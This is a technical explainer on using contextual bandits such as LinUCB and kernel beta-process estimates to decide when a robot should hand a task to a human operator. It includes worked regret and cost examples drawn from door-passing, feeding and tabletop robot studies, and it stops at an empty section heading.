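# Contextual bandits for deciding when a robot should defer to a human operator

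## What the robot decides and how a contextual bandit learns

A contextual bandit is a method for learning to make repeated choices. It observes the situation, picks one of a few options, and uses that option's result to choose better next time. Roboticists have applied it to robots that can work alone but sometimes fail, and that can call on a person. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) built such a system for a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. It had to drive from a marked patch of floor through a door that was partly closed, in one of eight positions. The robot could use its own controller or leave the driving to a person with a gamepad.

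*Deferral* means leaving the task to the person, who is called the *operator*. An *episode* is one attempt at the door, and the robot decides whether to defer once, at the start. The *context* is the information the robot has when it decides, here 30 depth readings from its sensor and three numbers for its estimated position and heading. The options are called *arms*, after the levers of slot machines. The door robot had two, "act alone" and "ask the operator".

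Each episode ends in a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Rigter and colleagues instead used penalties of 1 for using the operator, 5 for a failure that somebody then has to sort out, and 0 for succeeding unaided. Dividing these by 5 and subtracting from 1 gives rewards of 1 for succeeding alone, 0 for failing alone and 0.8 for an episode that the operator completes. Acting alone therefore has a higher expected reward than an episode the operator completes when its chance of success is above 0.8, the break-even probability.

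*Regret* is the reward lost by not choosing the best arm for each context. Over T episodes it is

R(T) = (expected total reward of the best arm in each episode) − (expected total reward of the arms chosen).

At a door the robot would get through nine times in ten, acting alone earns 0.9 on average and deferring earns 0.8, so each deferral adds 0.1 to the regret. At a door it would get through three times in ten, each solo attempt adds 0.5. Researchers can't calculate regret for a real robot because they don't know the true success rates, so they use it as a measure in theory and simulation.

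### Why the best current estimate is not enough

The robot has only its record to guide its choices. Using the record to pick the arm that looks best is *exploitation*. Picking an arm partly to learn how well it works is *exploration*, which gives up some reward now but can gain more later. Designers may want to skip exploration, especially on a robot that can hit a door frame. A rule that always picks the arm with the best current estimate is called *greedy*.

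In a simple example, the robot's true chance of passing at a single door position is 0.9, and the designer has told it that the operator is worth 0.8. The greedy rule lets the robot act alone while the average of its own attempts stays above 0.8. If the first attempt fails, the average is 0 and the robot defers forever, because watching the operator drive doesn't change that average. A first failure on the second, third, fourth or fifth attempt also leads to permanent deferral, since the averages are then 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8, none of them above 0.8. The chance of at least one failure in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A robot that passes all five times can still have several failures close together later on, which lower its average to 0.8 or below. Including these cases, half of such robots would eventually defer forever at a door that they pass nine times in ten, and would lose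 0.1 per episode from then on.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the general version, which depends on a *decoy*. This is a different set of rewards, consistent with the designer's assumptions, under which the wrong arm would be best and would yield exactly the reward it yields now. For the robot, the decoy is a world in which it nearly always hits the frame. While the robot keeps deferring, its data would be the same in that world as in the real one. The paper proves that whenever a decoy exists, a greedy rule that starts with one sample per arm has some chance of settling permanently on the wrong arm, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. That chance can be very small. However, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures remain substantially likely even after many initial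 samples.

However, Slivkins and colleagues also show that greedy choice can succeed when rewards are linear in the context and the contexts are diverse enough. The robot then gets varied data without deliberately exploring. For example, if it tries wide-open doors because they look safe, a linear model can use the results to predict how it will do at narrower ones. The length of the deployment also matters. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) points out that steadily growing regret eventually exceeds slower-growing regret, but this can take many episodes. Over a fixed number of episodes, the comparison depends on how likely the greedy rule is to get stuck and how much reward it loses when it does.

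### LinUCB step by step

The simplest form of exploration picks an arm at random in a small fraction of episodes. It experiments just as often at doors the robot has passed a hundred times as at doors it has never encountered. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) methods direct exploration toward uncertain arms by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimate and choosing the arm with the highest total. An arm can be chosen because its estimate is high or because little is known about it, and in the second case trying it shrinks the bonus.

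LinUCB is a contextual bandit algorithm for rewards that depend linearly on the context. Li, Chu and colleagues designed it to choose news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page (*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, 2010). Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues later built on it for a robot that feeds people who cannot feed themselves (*To Ask or Not To Ask*, 2024).

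For each arm, the algorithm stores a square matrix A, with one row and one column per feature of the context, and a vector b. A starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and b starts at zero. In every episode, the algorithm takes the context as a vector x and does the following.

1. For each arm it computes the coefficients θ = A⁻¹b. This is a *ridge regression*, an ordinary least-squares fit with a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, which keeps the fit well defined when an arm has hardly any data.
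2. It multiplies the coefficients by the context to get the estimated reward, xᵀθ.
3. It computes the bonus, α√(xᵀA⁻¹x). The square root is large when x points in a direction that this arm's past contexts have not covered. The designer sets α, the weight on uncertainty.
4. It picks the arm with the largest sum of estimate and bonus, and observes the reward r.
5. For that arm only, it adds xxᵀ to A and rx to b. The other arms stay as they were, since the episode produced no feedback about them.

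According to Li and colleagues, if the noise in the rewards is independent, setting α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2) ensures that the estimated and true expected rewards differ by no more than the bonus with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, α is about 2.36. They add that this value can be needlessly cautious and that tuning α may earn more reward. However, a larger, more "cautious" α makes the robot try uncertain arms more often, so a designer who raises it for safety will get more collisions with the door.

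For a fixed set of arms, Li and colleagues say that earlier proofs can be adapted to bound the regret at roughly the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. On a log of more than 33 million events, their method got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored context. The door robot's real-world trial ran for only 400 episodes. Over so few episodes, a long-run guarantee is less useful and the constants it leaves out matter more.

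### A worked example

Suppose the context x = (1, w) has two features. The constant 1 gives each arm a base level, and w is the width of the door opening, from 0 (barely passable) to 1 (fully open). The robot has acted alone once, at a fully open door, and it passed through and earned a reward of 1. The operator has handled four episodes, three at barely passable doors and one at a fully open door, and earned a reward of 0.8 in each. The robot now faces a half-closed door, so x = (1, 0.5).

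For "act alone", A is the identity plus xxᵀ for the one earlier attempt, so its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The vector b is (1, 1). The inverse of A has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), so θ = (1/3, 1/3). The estimate is 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.5. The quantity under the square root is also 0.5, and its root is 0.707.

For "ask the operator", A has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2), and b = (3.2, 0.8). That gives θ = (0.622, 0.089), an estimate of 0.667 and a root of exactly 0.5. Every reward so far was 0.8, but the estimate is lower because the ridge penalty still reduces it after four episodes.

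| Arm | Estimate | Uncertainty, √(xᵀA⁻¹x) | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0.500 | 0.707 | **1.207** | 0.854 |
| Ask the operator | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.167 | **0.917** |

A greedy rule would defer, and so would LinUCB with α = 0.5. With α = 1 the robot tries the door. (The totals above 1 are not probabilities. A linear model does not confine itself to the range from 0 to 1.)

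Suppose the robot fails. The reward is 0, so b stays at (1, 1), while the new context changes A to the matrix with rows (3, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.25). At the same half-closed door, the estimate for acting alone drops to 0.333 and the uncertainty to 0.577. The total is 0.911, below the operator's 1.167, so the robot defers to the operator at the next such door. If the robot had succeeded, the estimate would have risen to 0.667 and the total to 1.244, and it would have tried again. Because the linear model generalises across contexts, the failure also lowers the estimate at a fully open door from 0.667 to 0.5, though the robot has never failed at one.

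The operator's arm has a bonus in this example only because the algorithm started with no information about it. Rigter and colleagues, whose method estimates success probabilities differently, assumed that the operator always succeeds and gave that arm no uncertainty. If the example follows them and fixes the operator's value at 0.8, the robot does not defer after one failure, because its total of 0.911 is still above 0.8. A second failure lowers the total to 0.75 and the robot then defers, so fixing the operator's value leads to one more collision.

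### Earlier rules for when to ask

Robots asked humans for help long before they used bandits to decide when to ask. In Clouse (1996), *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, the learner kept a running estimate of each action's value in each state. When the values in a state were all about equal, the learner counted as uncertain and, as Rigter and colleagues describe it, asked a human which action to take. Several later robots also measured their uncertainty and asked for help when it crossed a threshold set by the designer.

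Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, showed how much depends on that line. Their learner steered a simulated car through slower traffic, and stopped to request a demonstration when its classifier had low confidence or when the situation was unlike anything it had seen. With the best single confidence threshold they could find by hand, it needed 1,008 demonstrations and ended up touching other cars 3.8% of the time. They then had the algorithm calculate a separate threshold for each of the classifier's decision boundaries, equal to the average confidence of the points it had got wrong there. That took 504 demonstrations, with contact 1.9% of the time. Rigter and colleagues list this work among the methods that need a hand-tuned threshold, which is true of the baseline but not of the main method. (One hand-picked number did survive: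 a situation counted as unfamiliar at three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations.)

The robot was confident when it made the mistakes that caused the remaining collisions, so a rule that asks for help only when confidence is low could not catch them. Chernova and Veloso let the teacher correct these mistakes afterwards, and the collisions were gone after a total of 703 demonstrations. A confidence threshold also ignores how much of the operator's time a request takes and how serious a failure would be. Rigter and colleagues set out to account for both.

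Researchers in supervised learning also studied deferral, starting from *rejection learning*, an older approach in which a classifier can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that a refusal usually passes the case to a person, who makes errors too. If a model is poor at recognising one type of melanoma and the doctor is worse, the model should answer anyway. They replaced the fixed penalty with the person's loss on each case and called the result *learning to defer*. They also proved that the two problems are equivalent when the person's loss is constant. This is true of the door robot, because its operator never makes errors and each deferral carries the same penalty.

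In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert answers. When all errors are equally bad, the ideal rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. They trained on a fixed sample of inputs, correct labels and expert decisions, so they could check both the classifier's answer and the expert's in every case.

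A robot has no such sample, because once the operator has driven it through the door, no label records whether it would have got through alone. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast within classification. Standard batch training uses the correct label and every expert's answer, while the paper's online learner gets feedback only on whether the action it chose was correct. Bandit deferral learns during operation, without the complete data set, so it has to explore.

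### What separates a bandit from full reinforcement learning

A contextual bandit assumes that the robot's choice in one episode affects the reward and what the robot learns, but not the context of the next episode, such as which door it faces. Full reinforcement learning drops this assumption, so it has to value an action by everything that follows from it.

The Turtlebot faced both kinds of problem. Within an episode, each movement determined where the robot started the next one, so Rigter and colleagues trained its controller by reinforcement learning. The robot decided whether to defer only once per episode, before its first movement. That decision did not affect the next episode's starting conditions, because the robot's starting point and the door's position were set at random each time. Banerjee and colleagues likewise chose a bandit for their feeding robot because the contexts, single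 pieces of food, arrive independently of one another.

Contexts may still change for reasons unrelated to the robot's choices. Li and colleagues note that their analysis holds when the features drift over time, so having more doors closed in winter is not a problem in itself. It is a problem when the robot's choices cause the change. A robot that fails may wedge itself in the doorway and begin the next episode there, and an operator who has answered ten calls in an hour may be slow to answer the eleventh. LinUCB would still count only the rewards of single episodes and ignore the later damage.

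Even the door experiment fits poorly with the related assumption that each arm's expected reward does not change over time. The robot's controller improved with practice, so choosing to act alone or to watch a demonstration affected how well the robot would do at later doors, though not which doors it met. Rigter and colleagues therefore estimated the controller's success only from its attempts within the latest 50 episodes.

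## Setting up the decision: choices, context, costs and feedback

Before the robot starts learning, the designer has to choose the arms, the context, the reward and what counts as one decision. That last choice largely determines how well the bandit's assumptions hold.

### What counts as one decision

Deciding once per episode keeps the door robot's choices from affecting later contexts, but it also means the robot can't call for help after it sets off. If it gets stuck halfway through, somebody has to rescue it, and the episode counts as a failure.

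A designer can instead let the robot decide again before every attempt. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a small tabletop robot that moves a cube into a tray and back out, in attempts of up to 48 seconds. Late in its first session, it failed twice to pick up the cube, hovering a centimetre or two above it. It would have kept retrying, because its software offered no other action from that position. If it had also been able to ask for help, it could have stopped there. The drawback of deciding before every attempt is that each attempt affects the next, because where the robot drops the cube determines the situation it faces afterwards.

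A robot can also decide many times during a task whether to defer. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot learns by imitating an operator, and control can pass between them at any time step. The robot hands over when its situation is unlike those in the operator's demonstrations, or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. The test for taking control back is stricter, which makes interventions fewer but longer. Switching during a task lets the operator save an attempt that is going wrong, but each handover changes what the robot meets next. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) also covers repeated requests for help during an exploration mission, and trains its policy by reinforcement learning on recorded data.

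The safest unit of decision for a bandit is one that ends with the robot and its surroundings in a state that does not depend on the last choice. On a long task, this may allow failures that calling the operator halfway through would have prevented.

### The arms and the context

The bandit's arms, or available actions, have to give the robot a real choice. In Telrandhe and Sharma's first session, the cube's position dictated whether the robot put it in the tray, took it out, or called a person because it was out of reach. Their planned bandit can also shift the cube within its region or ask a person to reset the scene.

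The option to act alone can be split into several arms. The feeding robot of Banerjee and colleagues had six arms for different ways of picking up a piece of food, plus one for asking the user. An extra arm is useful if it is sometimes the best one, but LinUCB learns about each arm separately, so adding arms leaves fewer episodes for learning about each.

The context may contain anything the robot knows before it chooses, but nothing it learns later. This is easy to get wrong when working from logs. For example, the length of an attempt may predict failure very well, but the robot doesn't know it until the attempt is over.

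More data will not make up for a missing feature. Rigter and colleagues added the door robot's estimated position to its depth readings because the sensor's view was too narrow for the readings alone to describe the situation. Suppose a robot gets through 95% of doors on dry floors and 45% on wet ones, half the floors are wet, and it can't tell wet from dry. Its estimated chance of success will settle at 70% for every door. If the break-even probability is 80%, it will defer at every door, including those on dry floors, which it should handle alone.

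A large context, by contrast, gives the bandit many coefficients to learn. The feeding robot used an image network to turn each photograph of food into 2,048 numbers, which Banerjee and colleagues took from just before the network's final layer. That layer is linear, so the numbers suit LinUCB. The researchers also pretrained the bandit on recorded attempts so that it didn't have to learn 2,048 coefficients per arm from scratch.

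Some useful features describe the people involved or the robot's recent record. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* uses the progress the robot can make on its own and the progress that follows an intervention. In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for simulated households that considers the time of day, its history with the person and the number of questions it may still ask. The number of questions left depends on the robot's earlier choices, so adding it to a bandit's context breaks the assumption that choices don't affect later contexts.

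### What the operator does and what the robot observes

An operator can do the task, name an action for the robot to carry out, or comment after the robot has acted. Each role gives the robot different information.

| What happens | What the robot observes | What it does not observe |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acts alone | Whether its chosen action succeeded | Whether the operator, or another of its own actions, would have succeeded |
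| The operator does the task | Whether the operator succeeded, and how | Whether the robot would have succeeded |
| The operator names an action and the robot carries it out | Which action the operator named, and whether it succeeded | How the other actions would have turned out |
| The robot acts and the operator comments | The operator's verdict on the chosen action | The verdict on other actions, unless the operator adds a correction |
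| The robot acts and the operator stays silent | Only that nobody commented | Whether the action was right |

The door robot's operator takes over the task completely, so deferring gives no information about how the robot would have done. This *one-sided feedback* makes exploration harder.

When the feeding robot asks for help, the user names a way of picking up the food, and the robot tries it and sees the result. The robot learns how well one of its own actions worked, but still learns nothing about the actions it didn't take. *Adaptive Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2019) notes the same limit for this task when the robot doesn't ask the user questions. If the user names the action the robot would have chosen anyway, the robot learns exactly how it would have done alone. A robot can therefore learn more about its own performance by asking for advice than by handing over the controls.

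In *A Comparison of Contextual Bandit Approaches to Human-in-the-Loop Robot Task Completion*, McNeill and Lyons (2019) of Fordham University simulated a room-tidying robot that receives an item and chooses where to put it from many possible destinations. A person may then leave feedback or say nothing. The robot always acts, so this isn't deferral. But some choices produce no reward at all, a problem that LinUCB's standard form doesn't cover. Silence might mean that the item is in the right place or that nobody looked.

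McNeill and Lyons compared LinUCB with ε-greedy, which explores by making occasional random choices. They improved ε-greedy by learning from episodes without feedback and carefully managing which past episodes it remembered, but plain LinUCB was simpler and still did better, both early on and overall. In a thesis on the same task, *A Contextual Bandit Approach to General Robot Intelligence with Commonsense Reasoning*, McNeill (2019) varied how often the person responded, from every episode down to a quarter of them. Combining the treatment of episodes without feedback with a database of everyday facts raised ε-greedy's early accuracy from about 10% to 40%. LinUCB reached about 90% accuracy overall, even with feedback in only a quarter of episodes. These results are encouraging for robots whose owners often don't respond, but the task was simulated, and misplacing an item is a mild failure.

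### The break-even rule

For a robot that chooses between acting alone and deferring, let p_r be its own chance of success and p_h the chance of success if it defers. The intervention cost c_d is the price of using the operator once, and the failure cost c_f is the price of a failed episode. The expected costs are

acting alone: (1 − p_r) × c_f

deferring: c_d + (1 − p_h) × c_f

Acting alone is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second. Dividing both by c_f and rearranging gives

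p_r > p_h − c_d/c_f.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With the door robot's costs, c_d = 1 and c_f = 5, it is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 for a perfect operator and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for an operator who succeeds 90% of the time. A robot with a 75% chance of success has an expected cost of 1.25 if it acts alone. Deferring has an expected cost of 1 with the perfect operator and 1.5 with the other, so the robot should defer only to the perfect operator.

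The same rule works when the operator only names an action for the robot to carry out. p_h is then the probability that the robot succeeds with that action. The derivation assumes that a failure has the same cost whether the robot or the operator causes it. If operators usually notice trouble and stop before they hit anything, the rule needs a separate, lower cost for their failures.

Rules of this kind predate their use with bandits. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived one for LookOut, an email assistant that estimated the probability that a user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut acted if this probability was above the point where acting and not acting had equal expected value. Adding the option of asking the user produced two thresholds, and LookOut asked when the probability fell between them. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation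 in responding to failures*, used expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should detect faults. This requires knowing both error rates, but robot designers tend to measure the robot's and assume a value for the operator's.

A UCB bandit adds an uncertainty bonus to its estimate of p_r before applying the rule, so the robot will sometimes act alone even when the estimate is below the threshold.

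### What happens when the prices are wrong

Only the ratio of the two prices affects the threshold. Doubling the intervention cost has the same effect as halving the failure cost.

| Intervention cost | Failure cost | Threshold, perfect operator | Threshold, 90% operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

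Rigter and colleagues varied the failure cost in a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block along a table. At failure costs of 3, 5 and 7, the robot used the operator in an average of 281, 332 and 421 of 1,200 episodes.

A wrong failure cost does harm only when the robot's chance of success lies between the correct threshold and the one in use. Suppose deferring to a perfect operator costs 1 and the designer sets the failure cost at 5. If failures really cost 10, the robot will wrongly act alone when its chance of success is between 0.8 and 0.9, and near 0.8 its expected cost is almost 2, compared with 1 for deferring. If failures really cost 2.5, the robot will defer needlessly between 0.6 and 0.8, but lose at most 0.5 each time. Setting the failure cost too low causes larger losses per decision, but over a narrower range of situations. If the robot's chances of success were spread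 evenly over both ranges, the two mistakes would add the same total cost. A designer who knows where most episodes fall can therefore tell which mistake would add more.

Wrongly assuming that the operator is perfect has a similar effect. If the operator succeeds 90% of the time, a robot using the 0.8 threshold defers unnecessarily when its own chance of success is between 0.7 and 0.8, and loses up to 0.5 per episode.

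### Where the prices come from

Rigter and colleagues define the two costs as the human time needed to drive the robot and the human time needed to recover it after a failure. Because both are times, a designer can measure them with a stopwatch and calculate their ratio without further judgement.

Telrandhe and Sharma took such measurements for their tabletop robot. A person needed 8.8 seconds to reset the scene on request, and each success took about 50 seconds of robot time. If a second of human time is worth a second of robot time, a reset pays only when it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.17. They replayed this rule on their logs, and at all ten points where the robot might have asked, the estimated gain was negative. The robot had placed the cube successfully in 8 of 13 attempts that came straight after a failed one, against 28 of 47 overall, so a fresh start had nothing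 to offer. The rule never asked for help, whether they valued human time at a twentieth of robot time or at four times as much. (The robot itself has not yet run with this rule.)

Operator minutes don't account for the burden of being interrupted. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on an operator as the number of switches multiplied by the sum of the switching delay and the length of an intervention. Ten interventions of 6 seconds and one of 60 seconds take the same working time, but with a switching delay of 20 seconds, their burdens are 260 and 80 seconds. *LazyDAgger* (2021) measures burden by the number of switches, which it reduced by up to 79% compared with an earlier method. How disruptive an interruption is also depends on what it interrupts. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task. A fixed c_d can't reflect that, which is one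 reason to measure workload directly.

Recovery time leaves out the robot's own lost time, the unfinished job and anything that broke. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, includes resets, takeovers, tool changes and maintenance in the human effort of running a robot, and warns that leaving out this effort overstates autonomy. If a robot succeeds after someone puts a cube back for it, the success was assisted, and the survey recommends reporting such successes separately.

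All these items can be converted to money and added together. *SUN* (2026) compares human teleoperation with an automatic system for collecting robot demonstrations, at $7.25 an hour for the person and $0.51 an hour for the processor. At that wage, a one-minute call costs 12 cents, but the comparison charges only for time spent actively collecting demonstrations. If an operator is paid for a whole hour and takes five one-minute calls, each call costs $1.45. The break-even rule should instead use the value of whatever else the operator would have done in that minute, because one more call adds nothing to the wage bill once the operator is on shift.

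Damage is harder to quantify because wear builds up slowly while breakage is sudden. Telrandhe and Sharma use the total movement of the robot's joints as a proxy for wear, but haven't yet related it to motor current or temperature. This measure would also miss a short collision that snaps a part.

Banerjee and colleagues avoid a common unit and use a weight w between 0 and 1. Their reward is w times the chance of success, minus (1 − w) times the user's workload if the robot asks. Under this reward, asking pays when

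gain in chance of success > workload × (1 − w)/w.

For a workload of 0.4, the gain has to exceed 0.4 if w is 0.5, but only 0.1 if w is 0.8. Timing the operator can't determine w, because it expresses how much bother someone will accept for a better result. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) notes that some users would accept more failures in exchange for fewer questions, while others would allow any number of questions. LookOut let users set either the values of the outcomes or the thresholds themselves. Even a threshold chosen by feel implies a judgment about how bad a failure is compared with a call. For example, asking a robot to defer to a perfect operator unless it is 95% sure amounts to treating a failure as 20 times as bad as a call.

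Evaluation scores penalize questions too. He and colleagues score their household assistant by dividing the number of steps it got right by the number of steps plus the number of questions. An extra question improves this score only if it increases the expected number of correct steps by more than the current score. At a score of 0.3, a question has to raise the chance of a correct step by more than 0.3, and at 0.8 by more than 0.8. The penalty for a question therefore rises as the robot improves, although the person answering it is no busier.

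Some designers set a budget for requests instead of a penalty for each one. In ThriftyDAgger, the operator specifies how often the robot should ask, and the software derives its thresholds from the situations encountered so far. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) connects the two approaches by searching for the penalty per request that keeps total requests within a limit. That search can fail when a robot makes many linked decisions. In one simulated task in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), no penalty the researchers tried produced an agent that finished with exactly two calls, possibly because a high penalty interfered with learning the task. The penalty is easier to tune when each episode has only one decision, because changing it just moves the threshold for asking. A budget ignores how much is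 at stake on a given day and allows the same share of requests on a hard day as on an easy one.

### Rare and severe failures

All these methods produce a single value for c_f, which works badly when a few failures are far worse than the rest. Suppose 99 failures in 100 take two minutes to fix, and the hundredth destroys equipment worth 1,000 minutes of work. The average loss is about 12 minutes. If calling a perfect operator takes one minute, the threshold is 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. It would be 0.5 for ordinary failures alone, and 0.999 where every failure is severe, such as at the top of a staircase. A robot using the average calls for help at doors where failing hardly matters. It also drives alone beside the stairs when it has a 95% chance of success, at an expected loss of 50 minutes.

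If the context shows where severe failures happen, the designer can let c_f depend on it. Often nobody knows this in advance, and the robot's log may be too short to include a severe failure. If a robot fails in a tenth of its attempts and one failure in 100 is severe, it has a severe failure once in 1,000 attempts on average. The chance of seeing none in 400 attempts is 67%, and a designer working from a log with none would set the failure cost at 2 instead of 12. When a rare event does appear in a short log, it makes the average too high. In two of Telrandhe and Sharma's ten-minute sessions, a single 130-second repair made up about 60% of all the human time.

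Average regret is a poor measure when a mistake can't be undone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that driving average regret to zero, the usual aim, still allows any number of serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. They instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. If that chance is 99.9% per round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds is about 37%.

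Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current situation. The learner never observes how safe an action was, because a round without a catastrophe doesn't reveal how likely one had been. They prove that, in general, any such learner must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their algorithm avoids both outcomes under two conditions. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough to learn, and an action that the mentor would take in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The algorithm then does almost as well as the mentor over the whole run, while the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero.

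LinUCB learns how well the robot performs alone by letting it act alone, so it has no built-in protection against irreparable failures. Where a failure would be irreparable, the designer has to remove the "act alone" arm before learning starts.

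## Choosing between a teleoperator and the robot's own controllers

Trial and error is an acceptable way for a robot to learn if a person can fix its failures. Rigter and colleagues worked on tasks of this kind, where typically the robot gets stuck in a doorway or a block ends up on the floor. Their system is an early example of bandit deferral. It is unusually complete because the robot learns to do the task while it learns when to hand it to a person.

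At the start of each episode, the system chooses one *controller* for the whole episode, meaning whatever turns the robot's sensor readings into movements. The controller can be the operator, a fixed controller that engineers programmed or trained beforehand and that can handle some situations, or a learned controller, a neural network that starts with no skill and improves during the deployment. On the real door robot, the system chose between the operator and the learned controller. In simulation, Rigter and colleagues also tested versions with all three.

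For each controller, the system predicts the probability of success from the current starting state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It combines the two numbers into a cost and picks the controller with the lowest cost, which runs until it succeeds, fails or reaches 50 time steps. The system then uses the result to update its predictions and the recorded movements to train the learned controller.

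### Predicting success from similar starts

If the robot always faced exactly the same starting state, it could simply count a controller's successes and failures there. A *beta distribution* turns two such counts, a for successes and b for failures, into a range of plausible success probabilities. Its mean and variance are

p = a/(a + b)

σ² = ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)).

With 2 successes and 1 failure, p is 0.67 and σ is 0.24. With 20 successes and 10 failures, p is the same but σ is only 0.08.

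A robot with 30 depth readings almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to borrow results from similar ones. Goetschalckx, Poupart and Hoey (2011), in *Continuous Correlated Beta Processes*, proposed a simple way to do this. One of their uses for it was stroke rehabilitation, where a patient who can push a handle against one resistance can probably manage a slightly higher one. Each result adds a full count to the state where it happened and a fraction of a count to other states. A *kernel*, a function K of two states that ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent), sets the fraction:

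a(s) = a₀ + the sum of K(s, sᵢ) over past successes

b(s) = b₀ + the sum of K(s, sᵢ) over past failures.

The starting values a₀ and b₀ represent the designer's beliefs before any data is collected. Rigter and colleagues used the kernel K(s, s′) = exp(−‖s − s′‖²/l), which falls smoothly with the distance between two states. The length scale l sets how far a result's influence spreads. For the real door, l was 2.1, so a result from a state about 1.8 away, measured across all 33 numbers in the state, had about a fifth of the weight of a result from the same state.

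The main advantage is speed. Prediction time grows in proportion to the amount of data, whereas the usual alternative, a logistic Gaussian process, takes about eight times as long when the data doubles. However, the update isn't a proper application of Bayes' rule. Goetschalckx and colleagues acknowledge this but say the alternatives need approximations too.

Accuracy depends heavily on the length scale. When Goetschalckx and colleagues used the method to classify handwritten digits, the best length scale gave an error of 3%, but the one that best fitted the training data gave 11%. They recommend choosing the length scale on separate data. Rigter and colleagues did this with a controller that could do about half the tasks. They recorded 50 attempts, then picked the length scale that best predicted the results of another 50.

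A fixed length scale also limits how accurate the estimates can become. However many half-closed doors the robot has tried, its estimate for them always includes some results from doors that are more open or more closed. *Efficient learning of smooth probability functions from Bernoulli tests with guarantees* (Rolland, Kavis and colleagues, 2018) shows that the estimate therefore doesn't converge to the true probability, but that it does if the kernel narrows at the right rate as data accumulates. Convergence is slow when states have many dimensions. For starting states spread evenly over d dimensions, halving the paper's bound on the squared error takes 2^((d+2)/2) times as much data, which is 8 times for d = 4 and about 185,000 times for d = 33. The door robot is probably closer to d = 4, because its 33 numbers mostly depend on the door's angle and the robot's position and heading.

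Rigter and colleagues label every state the robot passes through with the episode's final result, so a failed episode can leave up to 50 failure marks along its path. If ten of those states closely resemble the starting state, the predictor counts one failure there almost as ten. This spreads information quickly, but it makes the predictor overconfident because the marks all come from a single event.

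### The optimistic cost rule

The system computes an optimistic cost for each controller:

robot's own controller: (1 − p − ασ) × c_f

operator: c_d + (1 − p − ασ) × c_f

Here α is the exploration weight, as in LinUCB. Without the bonus ασ, this is the break-even rule. The perfect operator (p = 1, σ = 0) always has cost c_d.

The robot's own controllers start with a₀ = 0.245 and b₀ = 0.0612, which gives p = 0.8 and σ = 0.35. With c_d = 1 and c_f = 5, an estimate of 0.8 is exactly the break-even point, so the uncertainty bonus determines the choice between the operator and the controllers before any data comes in. The starting counts total only about 0.31, so one full result easily outweighs them.

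Suppose α = 1 and the learned controller has made at most one attempt. To keep the arithmetic short, the table counts only the state where that attempt started.

| Earlier result | a | b | p | σ | Optimistic cost | Choice (operator costs 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.061 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.75 | Act alone |
| Failure at the same state | 0.245 | 1.061 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 2.78 | Defer |
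| Failure at a state with kernel weight 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.261 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 | Act alone |
| Success at the same state | 1.245 | 0.061 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.46 | Act alone |

After a failure at the same state, p = 0.245/1.306 = 0.19. The optimistic cost is (1 − 0.19 − 0.26) × 5, or 2.78 before rounding, and the robot defers. If the failure happened at a less similar state, with a kernel weight of 0.2, it adds only 0.2 to b. The estimate still drops to 0.48, far below break-even, but the uncertainty rises from 0.35 to 0.41. The optimistic cost is 0.54 and the robot tries again. (A negative cost is impossible in reality. It arises because nothing stops p + ασ from exceeding 1, and it does no harm when the system only compares costs.)

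The robot switches to deferring at a kernel weight of about 0.29. It would also defer after a second failure at weight 0.2, which raises the cost to 1.44. With a lower exploration weight of α = 0.5, a single such failure would be enough, giving a cost of 1.56. Relying on the exploration bonus is risky because, if the true chance of success is 0.48, acting alone costs 2.58 on average, more than two and a half times as much as deferring.

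### Learning from demonstrations and practice

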